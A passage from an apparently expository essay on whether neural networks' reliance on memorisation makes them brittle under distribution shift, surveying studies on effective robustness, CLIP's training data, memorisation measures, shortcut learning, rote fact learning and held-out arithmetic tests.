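The models on the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift included nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines. Nearest-neighbour classifiers answer only by consulting stored cases, yet under these shifts they lose about as much accuracy as a neural network with the same ordinary accuracy would. This counts against the argument that relying on memory makes a model especially fragile, although copying stored cases did make these classifiers less accurate in general.

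*Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy under a shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the line is roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 78.3% on the original test should score 66.7% on the new one. ResNet-152, a standard network with that original score, got 67.0%, which is 0.3 points higher than expected, so its effective robustness was 0.3 points. If a different model with the same original score got 72%, its effective robustness would be 5.3 points. If a developer reports only a higher score under the shift, the model may just be better overall.

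Accuracy on shifted data does not always rise linearly with accuracy on familiar data. Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relation, giving an R² of only 0.44. Neighbouring pixel values in natural images tend to rise and fall together, whereas this noise varied independently from pixel to pixel. When the researchers gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, the R² rose to 0.93. CLIP's preprocessing constants are another reason models with similar ordinary accuracy can respond differently to noise.

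The models with the best ordinary accuracy can even be the worst under a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the training data contains wrong labels and there are many irrelevant features. One plausible explanation is that a model uses the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which reduces its accuracy only slightly while those features keep their usual values, but much more once they change.

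Researchers have since tested whether developers can use such regularities to predict accuracy on new data without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposed predicting it from how often pairs of models give the same answer. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of prediction methods, one agreement-based method ranked models' performance almost correctly on microscope images of cells (rank correlation 0.98) and slightly less well on drawings and other artistic images (0.93). *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns of spurious predictions for models trained on uncurated text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text. A straight line can also be an artefact. If each model in a two-category task gives a single answer to all inputs, the plot has at most two distinct points, which always lie on a line.

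### When the training data is the web

ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same categories, tests a shift in style for models trained on ImageNet. CLIP models do far better on it than the trend among models trained on ImageNet predicts. But they learned from hundreds of millions of images from the web, including many drawings, so the test may not be out of distribution for them.

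Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the question in their title, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, by deleting training data. They first confirmed that similarity matters. A CLIP model got 35% of the sketches right when they had no close counterpart in its training data, and up to 69% when there was a near-copy. Using CLIP's own representation to measure similarity, they then found the ImageNet training image closest to each sketch, and removed every image closer than that from a set of about 200 million web images. The remaining training data was no closer to any sketch than ImageNet was.

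After 8.3 million images close to those in ImageNet-Sketch were removed from CLIP's training data and the model was retrained, its accuracy on that test fell 5.4 points, from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, toys and other renditions, lowered accuracy 3.4 points, from 72.9% to 69.5%. The trend line for models trained on ImageNet would predict only about 14% on the sketches, so the retrained CLIP kept an effective robustness of roughly 31 points. Most of CLIP's success evidently did not depend on the nearest stored images.

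Deleting the closest drawing of a dog still leaves drawings of cats, horses and other dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the images left in the earlier experiment were renditions, such as drawings. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and used it to collect 57 million web images that were almost all photographs. For comparison, they drew 57 million images at random from the web collection, of which about 8% to 14% were renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

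The CLIP model trained only on photographs scored 17.8% on renditions, 21.8 points below the 39.6% scored by the model trained on the random mixture. On photographs, the first model did slightly better, with 39.7% against 37.0%. In relative terms, removing the whole style reduced accuracy on renditions by 55%, whereas removing the closest images had reduced accuracy by 11% on sketches and 5% on ImageNet-R.

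In these results, whether premise 1 holds depends on what the experimenter deletes. CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but not the ones most like the test image. There was some transfer between styles, since models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The second experiment is also better evidence for premise 3 than the rebuilt ImageNet, because people usually recognise a dog as easily in a clear drawing as in a photograph. However, changing from photographs to drawings alters nearly everything about an image's surface, so few people would call the shift small.

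### Inside and outside the training data

Critics often say that a network "only interpolates" between its training cases. In the strict mathematical sense, interpolation means predicting the output for a point inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation means doing so for a point outside it. The hull is the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. For points on a flat sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

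Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that on data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training points. As a rough illustration, suppose there are 1,000 training points and each coordinate varies independently, although real pixels do not. On any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to take each of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it lies between the smallest and largest training values with probability 999/1,001, or 99.8%. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so the probability that a new image stays within the range on every one is (999/1,001)^3,072, or about 0.2%. Every point inside the hull meets this condition, but most points that meet it are still outside.

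Test points can fall outside the convex hull of the training data even without a distribution shift. The appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example. If all data lie on a circle, a new point on the circle is always outside the convex hull of the training points, because the hull's edges are straight lines between neighbouring points. Yet the new point may be very close to a training case, and copying that case's answer may work perfectly.

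Arguably, the hull should be drawn in the network's representation, which has fewer dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional representation, but also calls the extent of the extrapolation limited.

If nearly every test point is outside the convex hull of the training data, then networks that succeed and networks that fail are both extrapolating. It is then false to say that either "only interpolates", and extrapolating in this sense is no achievement. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that extrapolation, defined this way, is a doubtful indicator of how well a model generalises. Critics such as Chollet can reply that by interpolation they mean something looser, such as blending nearby cases along the curved surface on which real data lie. This is reasonable, but it needs a measure of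 distance along the surface, chosen before anyone sees which inputs the network gets wrong.

Tests in materials science can look more novel than they are. A model in this field might predict a compound's energy from its composition and structure. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) created shifts by withholding every compound that contained a certain element, or an element from a certain row or column of the periodic table. They also withheld types of crystal structure. When they compared materials by the features that describe them, many of the test sets lay inside the region that the training data covered, even though a chemist would expect a model to struggle with an element it had never seen. Good scores on such a test are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate. With the rebuilt ImageNet, researchers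 made the opposite mistake and judged the new test set to be more like the original than it was.

### Questions to ask when someone calls a shift small

- By which measure is it small, and did the experimenter choose that measure before seeing the errors? A claim about pixels or characters needs a further argument before it bears on what the system finds similar.
- Do people find the changed inputs as easy as the old ones? The best evidence is a human score on both sets under the same conditions. Without one, greater difficulty could account for the loss.
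- Is the right answer still the same, and does the old method still produce it? If not, the change may be concept shift, and even a system with a perfect rule for the old task could fail.
- How did the experimenter select the changed inputs? Someone who keeps only the items that a model gets wrong has found examples of failure, but has not measured how common failure is.
- How much would another system with the same ordinary accuracy have lost? A nearest-neighbour classifier is a useful comparison if the claim is that memory causes the loss.
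- What was in the training data? If nobody can search it, "out of distribution" is a guess, and a good score may come from thousands of similar cases as easily as from a rule.

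## Memorising exceptions and learning rules in one network

A network can also score well by combining a rule with stored cases. A language model that turns "jump" into "jumped" by rule still has to store "went" as the past tense of "go". The argument that networks are brittle because they memorise leaves little room for this combination, since it treats evidence of memorising as evidence that the network has no rule. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on what counts as memorising, and researchers use the word for several different things.

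### Three measures of memorisation

Verbatim memorisation means reproducing a long stretch of training text word for word, as when a model is given the first line of a Shakespeare sonnet and completes the rest without an error. Word-for-word matching is of little use for detecting memorisation in short answers, because a model that answers "Paris" has repeated a word from its training data but might have worked the answer out.

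Counterfactual memorisation compares models trained with and without a particular case. For case i,

mem(i) = P(right on i | i in the training data) − P(right on i | i left out)

Suppose models answer 36 + 47 correctly 99% of the time if that sum was in their training data and 97% of the time if it wasn't. The score is the difference, 0.02, so seeing the sum in training adds little to their accuracy on it. For the birthday of an obscure person, the figures might be 95% and 1%, a score of 0.94. This is the deletion test of premise 1 applied to one case. It takes a lot of computation because it requires retraining the model without that case, so researchers have mostly used it on small models and data sets.

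Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, propose a cheaper measure, distributional memorisation, which is the extent to which a model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its training text. They take pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and estimate

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = (times both occur in the same document) / (times the question phrase occurs)

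If "Eiffel Tower" occurs 1,000 times and "Paris" appears in the same document 800 of those times, the value is 0.8. Distributional memorisation is the rank correlation between these values and the probabilities the model gives the same answers. It equals 1 if both put the pairs in the same order, and is close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses the same correlation but counts differently, predicting each word from the longest preceding string that occurs in the training text.

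These measures can disagree about the same answer. Thousands of documents place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, so deleting one has almost no effect and its counterfactual score is near 0, even if the model's confidence closely follows the counts. Wang and colleagues also define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so more of one always means less of the other, and their measure cannot test whether the two occur together. A low correlation may also mean only that the model is often wrong. No accepted definition of memorisation resolves these disagreements. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in large language models, roughly describes memorisation as learning with only a little generalisation, and acknowledges that there is no clear line between the two.

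### Why rare cases are worth storing

As Lampinen points out, networks that can fit random labels still generalise well when trained on real labels. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this for image networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). Random labels contain no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The ability to memorise therefore doesn't prevent a network from generalising, but this result doesn't show whether memorising is useful.

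Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that memorising training examples can be necessary for the best accuracy, because real data have a long tail of rare cases. Suppose a bird classifier learns from 10,000 photographs, and one new photograph in ten shows one of 1,000 equally rare varieties. Each variety has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it appears in the training set once on average. The chance that it appears exactly once is about 37%, so about 370 varieties have a single training photograph. Together they account for 3.7% of new photographs. If a network that has memorised the single photograph recognises the variety 90% of the time, and one that hasn't is right 10% of the time, failing to memorise these photographs lowers accuracy by 3.7 × 0.8, or about 3 percentage points.

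Some photographs that are the only example of their kind will be mislabelled, and training can't separate them from the correctly labelled ones. Storing them all is still better, because few new photographs will resemble a mislabelled one closely enough to be misclassified as a result.

By the same calculation, memory can make the classifier more robust to a covariate shift, contrary to the argument that memory leads to brittleness. If the developer takes the classifier to a region where rare varieties make up half of all photographs instead of a tenth, varieties with one training photograph account for 18.4% of the new inputs, and storing those photographs now raises accuracy by almost 15 points. This benefit depends on each variety looking the same in both regions.

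Later in 2020, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on standard image datasets by estimating counterfactual memorisation. They concluded that the memorised examples contributed significantly to accuracy on new images. This supports Feldman's argument, but they measured ordinary test accuracy, so the result does not show how well the same networks would perform under distribution shift.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

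Feldman treats memorising as a means to better accuracy on new cases. For a language model, recalling facts is also a goal in itself, and the same network must also apply rules. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a problem simple enough that they can calculate how well a learner can do both.

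Each training input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The rule uses a hidden list of weights, w, and gives the label +1 if the weighted sum w · x is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each input gets the rule's label with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, a coin toss decides the label, which is then called a "fact". The learner sees the inputs and labels but isn't told which labels are facts. With 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.1, about 100 labels are random, and about 50 of those agree with the rule by chance.

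To the learner, the facts are indistinguishable from errors in the data. The difference lies in how Farné and colleagues evaluate the result. They use two error rates:

- The memorisation error is the share of the randomly labelled training inputs for which the learner fails to return the stored label.
- The generalisation error is the share of new inputs for which its answer differs from the rule.

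Guessing gives a generalisation error and a memorisation error of 50% each. A learner that had learned the rule perfectly and nothing else would have errors of 0 and 50% respectively, because the rule carries no information about coin tosses.

A linear model can only compute a weighted sum of the d numbers, so it must trade off memorising exceptions against learning the rule. Changing its single set of weights to fit a random label also moves its answers away from the rule. At the settings that Farné and colleagues plot, the model never gets both errors reasonably low.

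Kernel regression, which answers by adding up similarities to all the training cases, has spare capacity. How it can use this capacity depends on the kernel. Let ρ be the dot product of two inputs divided by d, so that an input compared with itself gives about 1. As far as the theory is concerned, any kernel in the class that Farné and colleagues study behaves like

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strength of the two terms. If d is 10,000, two unrelated inputs typically have a ρ of about 0.01 in size, positive or negative. The linear term is then small for any one pair, but thousands of cases follow the same rule, so their contributions add up. The squared term is only about 0.0001 between different inputs and 1 between an input and itself. The learner can therefore use it to change its answer for one particular input while hardly affecting any other.

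Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, determines how much of this capacity the learner uses. As the penalty approaches zero, every kernel with a squared term recalls all the facts. A larger penalty makes the learner fit individual labels less closely, which can help it learn the rule but makes it forget facts. At one ratio of μ₁ to μ⋆, a learner that minimises squared error avoids this trade-off. With almost no penalty, it recalls every fact and also has the lowest generalisation error that any of these kernels and penalties can achieve. The ratio is about 1.03 if 10% of the labels are facts and about 0.43 if half of them are, so the squared term needs to be stronger when there are more facts.

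For example, with ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 training cases for each of the d dimensions, even the best possible method gets 20.1% of new inputs wrong, because the data are too few to determine the rule. The kernel learner with the best ratio gets 20.8% wrong and recalls every random label. A linear model with the right penalty has the same error rate but doesn't recall every label, so memorising the facts doesn't make the kernel learner less accurate on new inputs than the linear model. However, with 100 times as much data, the error of kernel methods eventually falls only about tenfold, while the error of the best possible method falls a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues prove the kernel rate for squared error and conjecture that it also holds for another common loss. They leave open whether a neural network could match the faster rate and still store the facts.

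The researchers also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave each of 1,228 photographs of cars a random label. The training set contained 6,144 images, and the researchers measured generalisation on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks without regularisation, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with a range of penalties. When the earlier layers had random, untrained weights, the penalty that gave the best results on cats and dogs made the network fail to reproduce many of the car labels. Training a two-layer network reduced this conflict between generalising and memorising. In a four-layer network with about the same number of parameters, the version with the lowest error on cats and dogs still reproduced every car label.

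This is good evidence against the idea that storing exceptions must prevent a network from learning a rule, though the task may be easier with photographs than it is in the theory. Cars look different from cats and dogs, so a network could learn to treat them separately, whereas "go" looks like any regular verb.

The model has little bearing on brittleness, however, because new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the learner only has to recall a fact when it sees exactly the same input again. The exceptions are also random, so a learner that memorises them misses no pattern.

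### When exceptions are evidence for a better rule

In real data, exceptions to a simple pattern may show that it is the wrong pattern to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) use the example of telling cows from camels when most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The background is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make an animal a cow or a camel. The few camels on grass are the best evidence that the network should classify by the animal instead of the background.

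Bayat and colleagues reduce this to three kinds of input. One number describes the animal, another describes the background, and many more are noise that differs from image to image. They adapt the setup from earlier work, including *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), which links the problem to models with more parameters than necessary. In Bayat and colleagues' experiment, the background matches the animal in 90% of training cases and has a signal five times stronger, so the network learns the background sooner.

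Without the noise, the network first learns to classify by background, which gets the typical cases right. Only the exceptions then produce sizeable errors, and training changes the weights to reduce those errors. Only the animal distinguishes a camel on grass from a cow on grass, so the network has to rely more on the animal, and it ends up classifying both common and uncommon combinations correctly.

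With the noise, the network can instead recognise each exception by its own noise pattern. The training error then drops to zero, so nothing pushes the weights towards the animal. Bayat and colleagues compare this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre and explained planets that seemed to move backwards by adding smaller circles to their orbits.

The resulting network's perfect training score does not show that it can fail on new images. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training images are typical and 100 are exceptions. A network that uses the background to classify the 900 and memorises the 100 scores 100% in training. It scores 90% on new images with the same mixture, 50% if backgrounds become independent of the animals, and 0% if every image is an exception.

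Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. They assume a vanishing penalty on weights, a growing number of training cases, enough noise features to tell the cases apart and a strong enough background signal. The model then fits all its training data but predicts the labels of all but a vanishing fraction of new images from the background alone. The result holds even if the background matches the animal in only slightly more than half of the training cases. If the noise vanishes, the same training method leads to a model that relies only on the animal.

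This failure is brittleness in the full sense, because putting a cow on sand doesn't change the method for recognising it or make it harder for a person to recognise. But the cause is more specific than reliance on memory. The failure requires both a shortcut that is easier to learn than the real feature and enough capacity to store the cases that the shortcut gets wrong. Neither alone produced the failure in the experiment or the theory.

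Similar failures occur on standard tests. The table gives results for Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, and CelebA, a collection of faces. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and irrelevant feature.

| Data set | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 72.6% |
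| Waterbirds | Memorisation-aware | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | Standard | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CelebA | Memorisation-aware | 92.4% | 90.5% |

Bayat and colleagues propose memorisation-aware training as a remedy. They first train two networks on separate halves of the data and use each to predict the labels of the half it has not seen. A network that relies on the background will label an unseen camel on grass as a cow, and this error identifies the image as an exception. The researchers then train the final network with these predictions added to its outputs. For a typical cow, the added prediction is already right, so the final network has little left to learn. For the camel on grass, it must find evidence strong enough to outweigh the wrong prediction.

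The gain in worst-group accuracy is consistent with the explanation that less memorisation caused it, but does not prove it. The method also gives the exceptions more weight, which could raise this accuracy by itself.

A photograph of a camel on grass and the only photograph of a rare bird can look the same during training, because the common pattern fails on both. Memorising the bird improves accuracy because the network has no better way to learn that variety, but memorising the camel does harm because it removes the reason to learn what a camel looks like. A count of memorised cases can't distinguish these situations.

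### Reusing facts learned by rote

Memorised facts might also be brittle if a model could retrieve them only in the wording it learned. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested this with invented facts, which no model could already have learned. They created 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother or a book and its author. They first trained a language model repeatedly on the pairs, with a meaningless symbol joining the two names (for example, "Gene Finley" and "Cody Ross"). They then trained it briefly on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

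After 20 passes through the rote data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 answered 36% of differently worded questions correctly. A second phase of training, with one pass through 50 facts per relation, all in the same question template, raised this to 76%. For pairs that had never appeared with a question, the average probability of the correct name rose from 0.18 to 0.79 when the question used the trained wording. Unrelated questions about the same people did not show this gain, so the model had not merely learned to produce the second name whenever it saw the first. It could also answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the second phase was entirely in English.

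In this experiment, training well beyond the point of perfect recall made the facts easier to use. The model could recall all 100 facts about authors after six passes through the rote data. When the second phase began at that point, the model correctly answered 89% of newly worded questions. When it began after 20 passes, the model correctly answered 98%, and the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.41 to 0.69. Even a single fact with a single question in the second phase was enough for the model to answer about 75% of new wordings.

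The model generalised across ways of asking for a fact. It could not have named a mother whose name it had never stored, so premise 1 was true of its answers. But premise 3 was largely false, because the model usually retrieved the right stored fact when a question came in a new wording or even a new language. The rote phase alone was not sufficient for this. During its earlier training on ordinary text, the model had learned how questions relate to one another, and the second phase connected the meaningless symbol to that knowledge.

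These results cast doubt on a popular way of detecting memorisation. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) alter programming prompts in small steps and record the largest drop in a model's performance from one step to the next. They assume that performance falls sharply on memorised items and gradually on items the model can solve in general. They tested eight models on 19 benchmarks, including Defects4J, a set of software bugs that many researchers suspect is in the training data. Sensitivity scores on Defects4J were 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other tests of program repair, and Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may be generalising on it after all.

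A test can measure memorisation by how badly a model copes with small changes to its prompts. Wu and colleagues' model would pass such a test on facts it had learned entirely by rote, so a low score can't rule out memorisation. A high score doesn't establish it either, because a model may also fail on altered prompts if it lacks the relevant knowledge, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge. The test also can't show whether memorisation causes brittleness, because it uses brittleness to measure memorisation, and the two will therefore go together whether or not one causes the other.

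### A trade-off in small transformers

Wu and colleagues started with models that could already process several languages. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, from scratch and found a conflict between memorising facts and learning rules. One task was addition and subtraction with the digits 0 to 9, which makes 200 problems. They withheld the four that combine 5 and 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5) from training. The other task was to memorise 50 statements about capital cities. They trained networks of four sizes on each task separately and on both together, and tested them ten times on each withheld problem.

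| Network | Withheld problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, capitals only | Withheld problems, both tasks | Capitals, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 14, one layer | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| Width 28, one layer | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| Width 56, one layer | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| Width 384, six layers | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The smallest network, with about 1,500 parameters, solved the withheld arithmetic problems but couldn't store the capitals. The larger ones stored the capitals and solved every arithmetic problem they had seen, but none of the withheld ones. If one of the withheld problems had been in the training data, they would presumably have learned it like the others, so by the counterfactual measure their knowledge of it would be almost pure memorisation. Neither equal regularisation for all four sizes nor training the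 largest network for 1.5 million steps changed the pattern, although some networks begin to generalise long after they have memorised their data.

Barron and White conclude that a network with ample capacity can memorise, and that limiting its capacity forces it to find structure. Their evidence is thin. The 40 trials cover only four problems, all made from the same two digits, and the largest network used a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others. The width-28 network had the same settings as the smallest, so comparing those two is fairer.

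The smallest network's success was also narrow. When Barron and White gave it numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and 4.75% of the subtractions. It had evidently learned to fill gaps between familiar problems, but not the procedure for adding numbers. Barron and White describe this as shallow extrapolation.

Capacity affects what a network can do, but training determines which solution it finds. This probably explains why the results seem to contradict the Rules-and-Facts model, in which extra capacity makes it easier to combine a rule with facts. In that model, the kernel contains a term that fits the rule exactly, and there are more than twice as many training cases as weights to estimate. Nothing comparable guides a transformer towards addition when a list of 196 answers reduces its training error just as well. Barron and White also cite earlier work in which a transformer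 of the same general design learned to add and multiply 7-bit binary numbers it had not been trained on, so the conflict is not inherent in the architecture. Their experiment shows that a network with ample room for both a rule and a list of facts may still fail to learn the rule.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

Researchers can look for signs of memorisation in the training data of a model trained on hundreds of billions of words. Wang and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training text is public. They found clear distributional memorisation on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with a rank correlation above 0.35 between the models' probabilities and phrase counts in the training text. The correlation was not statistically significant on translation or on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

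The trends with model size also differed between the two tasks. Larger models did better on trivia and followed the counts more closely. They also did better in translation, but produced more phrase pairs that occurred together in no training document, which suggests that the gain came from something other than copying common pairs. Translation was still better for languages with more related phrase pairs in the data, so the models needed relevant text but did not closely reproduce its frequencies.

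Wang and colleagues' results on mathematics are much weaker evidence. The Pythia models solved less than 5% of the GSM8K problems in the main analysis, too few to show how they reach correct answers. The researchers therefore compared the text of the models' reasoning with the correct reasoning instead of counting right answers. The lack of a correlation with phrase counts may be due to poor reasoning just as easily as to a general method.

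Correlations also do not show whether the documents caused the answers. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated how much training on each document raised the probability of the right answer. They did this by comparing gradients, much as the path kernel in Domingos's theorem does, and summed these estimates over several stages of training, for 50 documents per question. The estimated influence was largest for trivia, smaller for a broad set of exam questions and smallest for translation. Documents that contained both phrases of a pair had more influence than documents that contained only the answer phrase.

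In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues used a related method on larger models to compare factual questions with simple mathematical problems. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on mostly different documents. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, and they often demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code.

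Premise 1 may therefore be roughly right about how a model answers factual questions but misleading about how it does mathematics, where it seems to reuse methods more than answers. This is closer to Chollet's stored procedures than to a store of solved tickets. But influence estimates are approximations, and neither group retrained a model without the influential documents. A document that demonstrates a method can also teach a model a version that works only for familiar numbers, and the estimates would look much the same.

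## Telling a learned rule from a collection of cases

An experimenter who controls the training data can remove chosen cases, retrain the model and test it on those cases. This tests for a rule more directly than influence estimates do. Researchers have done this with sums, logic puzzles and maps, and the results are most relevant to premise 4, that a system has neither a rule nor adaptation to use when a stored case does not fit.

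### Leaving out a square of sums

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, distinguish case-based from rule-based reasoning by how a model's answers depend on its training data. A model is case-based if removing the training cases close to a question greatly lowers its accuracy on that question, and rule-based if removing them makes no serious difference. The definition does not require the model to search a database, as classical case-based reasoning does.

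Every rule depends on some memorised facts. Someone who adds 42 and 57 on paper must know that 2 + 7 is 9 and that 4 + 5 is 9. Hu and colleagues call such facts unit rules. They count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite number of unit rules and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them all. Column addition needs at most 200, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. A model that gets 42 + 57 right only because it has seen that sum needs a separate fact for every pair of numbers.

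The Leave-Square-Out test uses the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, laid out as a grid. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained on all of them except the square of 441 sums in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60. This left more than 95% of the grid for training, yet the model solved only the missing sums near the edge of the square and failed on those in the middle. When it was trained on a random 70% of the grid instead, it got every remaining sum right.

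The remaining data contained everything needed to work out the missing answers, because every number and every total in the square also appeared outside it (50 + 50 has the same answer as 30 + 70). Holes also appeared when the researchers moved the square, enlarged the grid to 500 by 500, or balanced how often each number occurred. They found the same pattern in four other tasks, including addition in base 9 and word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits.

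But copying can't explain the perfect score on the random split. The training cases closest to 50 + 50 are sums such as 49 + 50, whose answers differ from 100 by one. The model must have adjusted or combined what it learned from neighbouring sums. It could do this over short distances, since GPT-2 solved the whole square when its side was 10 instead of 20. The middle of the smaller square is six steps from the nearest training case, compared with eleven for the larger one. Premise 4 is therefore false of GPT-2 close to its training cases but true further away.

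A hole also has two possible causes. The model may consult neighbouring cases when it answers, or it may have needed those cases during training to learn the right function. Infinitely many functions equal a + b outside the square and something else inside it, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. A person would choose addition because it is simpler, but the training objective does not require a network to do so. The hole shows that the model did not learn the general rule, but it does not show how the model computes the answers it gets right.

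### Writing out the steps

Hu and colleagues then trained the models to write out column addition digit by digit in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. This greatly raised accuracy in the larger squares, and the holes shrank to triangles. With the original square removed, GPT-2 solved sums like 42 + 43 but scored almost zero on sums like 47 + 48. The first sum needs 4 + 4 in the tens column, which the model could learn from the units column of other sums. The second needs 4 + 4 + 1, which no training case contained, because the units column never receives a carry and every pair of numbers in the forties lay inside the removed square. The model also failed on sums such as 57 + 58, where the tens column passes a carry to the hundreds.

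They conclude that the models recite steps they have seen and cannot generalise them. That is less clear by their own definition, because the steps are few, an ordinary training set would cover them, and removing the square happened to delete some of them. The models seem to have learned a rule with gaps. They applied familiar steps to pairs of numbers they had never seen together, which they could not have done with only a collection of whole sums. But they had learned each step as a separate fact, whereas a person who knows 4 + 4 can work out 4 + 4 + 1.

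### Larger models and unfamiliar digits

GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, so Hu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion. After training from scratch on base-9 addition, the larger model solved 30.2% of the sums in the removed square, compared with 92% when the test sums were held out at random.

The version that had already learned from ordinary text had no clear hole after fine-tuning on base-9 addition, and its errors lay along diagonals both inside and outside the square. Hu and colleagues caution that its earlier training may have included such sums. To make this less likely, they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The hole then returned, so any general method the model had for base-9 addition was tied to the usual digits.

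The strongest model they tested was GPT-3.5, which added numbers up to 699 written in base 9. They removed a square covering 18.5% of the grid from the training data, and the fine-tuned model still solved 97.5% of the sums in it, compared with nearly 100% on a random split. They take the remaining errors as a sign of case-based reasoning, but the success is more informative. The middle of the square is 151 steps from the nearest training case, and GPT-3.5 solved only about 9% of three-digit base-9 sums before fine-tuning, so it had evidently learned a method that works far from its training cases, though not perfectly. Premise 4 is therefore mostly false of GPT-3.5 on this task, although it holds for GPT-2 in the middle of a much smaller square.

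### Giving the model the rule

In rule-following fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues put the rule in the prompt as a short program for column addition. They trained models to quote the relevant line of the program at each step, carry it out and record the result. They used numbers of one to five digits for training and tested the models on longer ones.

Llama-2-7B solved 91.1% of nine-digit sums with this training, but fewer than 40% with scratchpad training. GPT-3.5 scored above 95% on 12-digit sums after only 100 training examples. Quoting the rule at each step mattered most. Deleting the program from the prompt had little effect as long as the model still quoted its lines while working, but accuracy fell sharply when it stopped quoting them.

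Most of the remaining errors were slips. For example, when the program required the model to remove the last digit from a list, it sometimes removed two. The model had chosen the right line but carried it out wrongly, which is the distinction Marcus's Tower of Hanoi example raised. Slips can add up over a long problem. A model that performs each digit's step correctly 99.5% of the time gets about 94% of 12-digit sums right and 86% of 30-digit sums, although it follows the same rule throughout. A gradual loss of accuracy with length is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a rule.

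Hu and colleagues wrote the rule for these models, so the experiment shows only that a transformer can follow a rule well beyond the lengths it trained on. It did not test whether a transformer can find a rule without help.

### Networks that find a rule late

Small transformers can learn a rule for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 59, for instance, 50 + 20 is 11, because 70 is 11 more than 59. A network trained on some of these sums may first memorise them and do badly on the rest, then become accurate on the rest long after it has fitted the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

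Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of such networks in 2023 and found an algorithm. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. In the example, 50 is 50/59 of a full turn, or about 305 degrees, and 20 is about 122 degrees. Together they make 427 degrees, which is one full turn plus 67 degrees, the angle for 11. A network can add angles without storing any sums, by using the identity

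cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

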